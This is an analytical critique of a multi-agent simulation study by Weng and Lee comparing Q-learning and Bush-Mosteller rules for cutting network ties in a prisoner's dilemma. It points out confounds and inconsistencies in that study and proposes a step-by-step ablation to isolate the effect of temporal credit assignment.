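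Lee then worked with Yi-Ning Weng on a version that used Q-learning, in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*. They kept a Bush-Mosteller baseline, but it decided only whether to cut a connection, a smaller role than in the earlier study. As they describe the model, agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.9 to choose between cooperating and defecting, whichever rule governed the connections.

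### The direct comparison

Weng and Lee simulated networks of 10,000 to 100,000 players with an average of four neighbours each, though a few hubs had many more. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. A player who defected on a cooperator received 1 + c, and the cooperator received −c. The value of c ranged from 0 to 0.3.

Each player kept separate Q-learning estimates for every neighbour, so it could cooperate with one and defect against another. Its state was the number of cooperators in the pair's last round (0, 1 or 2). At regular intervals, ranging from 1 to 10,000 rounds, a player that had cooperated with a neighbour who defected could cut that connection and find a new partner. For these decisions, the Q-learning player had a second set of estimates, which it updated with the total payoff since the last decision.

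When players used Q-learning to choose both their moves and their connections, and could rewire every round, cooperation was above 90% for most payoffs up to c = 0.18. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation dropped sharply, especially when c was above 0.15. It partly recovered at 10,000 rounds when the dilemma was mild. Frequent rewiring let players escape exploitation, and very rare rewiring gave hubs time to consolidate cooperative relationships.

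To compare rules for cutting connections, Weng and Lee fixed c at 0.18 and combined each rule with different ways of finding a new partner. If a player looking for a similar partner had cooperated in more than half of its moves, it sought a cooperator. Otherwise, it sought a defector.

| Rule for cutting | New partner | Cooperation at different intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% chance | random | the baseline |
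| Fixed 10% chance | a cooperator | almost complete at 1 round, then falls to the baseline |
| Fixed 10% chance | a similar player | best at 10 rounds, then approaches the baseline |
| Bush-Mosteller | random | moderate, above the baseline, with a dip at intermediate intervals |
| Q-learning | random | high, except for a dip at 100 rounds |
| Bush-Mosteller | a cooperator or a similar player | above the baseline, with a dip around 1,000 rounds and a partial recovery at 10,000 |
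| Q-learning | a cooperator or a similar player | above 0.8 at every interval |

Weng and Lee attribute the gap to temporal credit assignment. In their account, Q-learning players can judge the long-term value of a relationship, while Bush-Mosteller players depend on immediate feedback, which works poorly when they rarely make decisions.

Partner selection accounts for some of the difference, because Q-learning players who found new partners at random also had a dip. Weng and Lee also describe c = 0.18 as close to a threshold beyond which cooperation begins to fail as rewiring becomes rarer, so small differences in settings could have large effects there.

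Some of Weng and Lee's results may also be inconsistent. In their plots of cooperation over time, cooperation among Q-learning players mostly stayed low when the interval was 10,000 rounds, with a modest recovery late in the run. That is hard to reconcile with the cooperation above 0.8 that they report at every interval, unless the comparison across intervals used longer runs. They also give the number of runs behind some of the curves as both 30 and five.

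### What else differed

The two rules for cutting connections differed in several ways besides foresight.

| | Q-learning | Bush-Mosteller |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on later payoffs | γ = 0.9 | none |
| Random decisions | 2% | 20% |
| State | three values | none |
| What the player stores | an estimate for cutting and for keeping, in each state | one probability of cutting |
| Use of the interval's payoff | added to the estimates | passed through tanh(2(payoff − 1.1)) |

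If a random decision is equally likely to be either choice, a Bush-Mosteller player that would otherwise keep a connection cuts it by accident 10% of the time, and a Q-learning player 1% of the time. If two cooperating neighbours each defect by accident in 1% of rounds and can rewire every round, one of them can cut the connection in response to an accidental defection about once in 50 rounds. A Bush-Mosteller pair would then lose its connection this way about once in 500 rounds, and a Q-learning pair about once in 5,000.

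How much a learner explores can change what it learns, even when the algorithm stays the same. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) simulated pairs of Q-learners in a game where cooperation is always the better move. They almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally when they began by exploring in every round, but when they began by exploring 2% of the time, the strategy they learned depended on their starting estimates.

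The lack of a state could also hurt the Bush-Mosteller player. Suppose it cuts off an exploiter and then has a good interval with its new partner. The rule strengthens the player's last decision, which was to cut, so if the probability carries over, the player becomes more likely to drop the good partner too. A learner with a state can keep separate estimates for leaving a defector and leaving a cooperator. It is unclear how much separate estimates helped Weng and Lee's players, because only a player whose cooperation had met with defection could cut. If that condition refers to the latest round, every decision about cutting was made from the same state.

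The payoff signal may be the biggest problem. Weng and Lee use the "periodic payoff" from a neighbour, apparently the total over the interval, and compare it with an aspiration level of 1.1. If the interval is one round, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, which is slightly below the aspiration level and produces a stimulus of −0.20. Over longer intervals, the total soon becomes so large that tanh saturates. The next table shows the stimulus for a player who always cooperates.

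| Neighbour cooperates in | Payoff per round | Stimulus after 10 rounds | Stimulus after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of rounds | −0.06 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 20% of rounds | 0.06 | −0.79 | 1.00 |
| 50% of rounds | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% of rounds | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After 100 rounds, a neighbour who cooperates one time in five is as satisfactory to the Bush-Mosteller player as one who always cooperates. The Q-learning player can tell them apart because it receives totals of about 6 and 100. With a stimulus of 1 or −1, the Bush-Mosteller player also forgets everything before the latest interval and repeats or reverses its last decision. This could explain why it does badly at intermediate intervals, but not why it partly recovers at 10,000 rounds.

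Dividing the total by the number of rounds would not be enough. The average payoff from mutual cooperation is 1, still below the aspiration level of 1.1, so a player would be disappointed even if both players always cooperated. The aspiration level would have to lie between the payoffs for mutual defection (0) and mutual cooperation (1). Lee, Chen and Shi had found that the aspiration level and the sensitivity to payoffs affect cooperation, but Weng and Lee report results for only one value of each. They also describe 1.1 as a constant aspiration level in one passage and as a factor for updating it in another.

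Foresight is a less natural explanation for a gap at intermediate intervals. A player who replaces an exploiter with a steady cooperator gains 1.18 points per round at once, and a learner with γ = 0 would learn from that gain. If the new relationship takes 50 rounds to become cooperative, the payoff over an interval of 1,000 rounds already includes almost all of the benefit. Looking ahead should therefore help most when the interval is short. At an interval of 10,000, a learner also has little time to learn to look ahead, since a run of the usual 100,000 rounds includes only ten decisions.

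Weng and Lee's published estimates do not settle the matter. Their sample table for moves gives defection a higher value than cooperation in all three states, although its caption describes a cooperative environment. In their table for connections, keeping the neighbour has a higher value than cutting the tie after mutual defection (0.92 to 0.14), while cutting has the higher value after mutual cooperation (0.65 to 0.28). Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini found roughly the opposite when they let Q-learners decide which partners to keep. Their learners came to cut ties with defectors and stay with cooperators.

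Swapping the row labels in both tables would give sensible behaviour, so Weng and Lee may have mislabelled them. But the estimates would still be small. With γ = 0.9, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no estimate in the table for moves exceeds 0.60.

Weng and Lee report no run with γ = 0 in the main text or the appendix. Their experiment therefore shows that one complete set of design choices outperformed another at c = 0.18, but not how much of the difference is due to credit assignment.

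### A comparison that would isolate credit assignment

A fair test would start from the published Bush-Mosteller player and change one feature at a time until it becomes the published Q-learning player. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Player | What the step from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Bush-Mosteller as published | starting point |
| Exploration reduced from 0.2 to 0.02 | effect of random decisions |
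| Average payoff instead of the total, with a tuned aspiration level and sensitivity | effect of the payoff signal |
| A separate probability of cutting for each state | effect of having a state |
| Q-learning with γ = 0 | effect of storing estimates instead of probabilities |
| Q-learning with γ = 0.9 | effect of temporal credit assignment |

The last step isolates the disputed effect because it changes only the discount factor, provided both Q-learning players have the same starting estimates, learning rate and networks. The order of the earlier changes might affect how much each seems to matter, so an experimenter should try more than one order. The Bush-Mosteller player should also get as much tuning as its rival.

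Weng and Lee's model uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9 for moves throughout, so moves and connections need separate tests. Testing γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 for each, in all four combinations, would be enough. On a connection that neither player can cut, cooperating always loses 0.18 in the current round, so a player with γ = 0 for moves should learn to defect. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable only when γ exceeds 0.18. Foresight could therefore matter a lot for moves but little for connections, and the published comparison used the Bush-Mosteller rule only for connections.

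The experiment should also vary the exploration rate for both values of γ. Short-sighted Q-learners (γ = 0) can keep cooperating if they explore too little. Under Geng and colleagues' condition for learners without a state, too little means an exploration rate below about 61% at c = 0.18. Cooperation at γ = 0 would then result from insufficient exploration, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of foresight.

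Two simpler settings would check that the test works. In the first, a Q-learner whose state records its own last move would play the 4, 3, 1, 0 game against a fixed tit-for-tat partner. The correct answer is already known in this case, since the learner should defect at γ = 0 and cooperate at γ = 0.9. If the experiment cannot detect that difference, it is unlikely to detect a subtler one on a network. In the second, players would meet a new, anonymous partner every round. Looking ahead should bring no advantage there, so any difference in results between the two values of γ would have to come from another part of the design.
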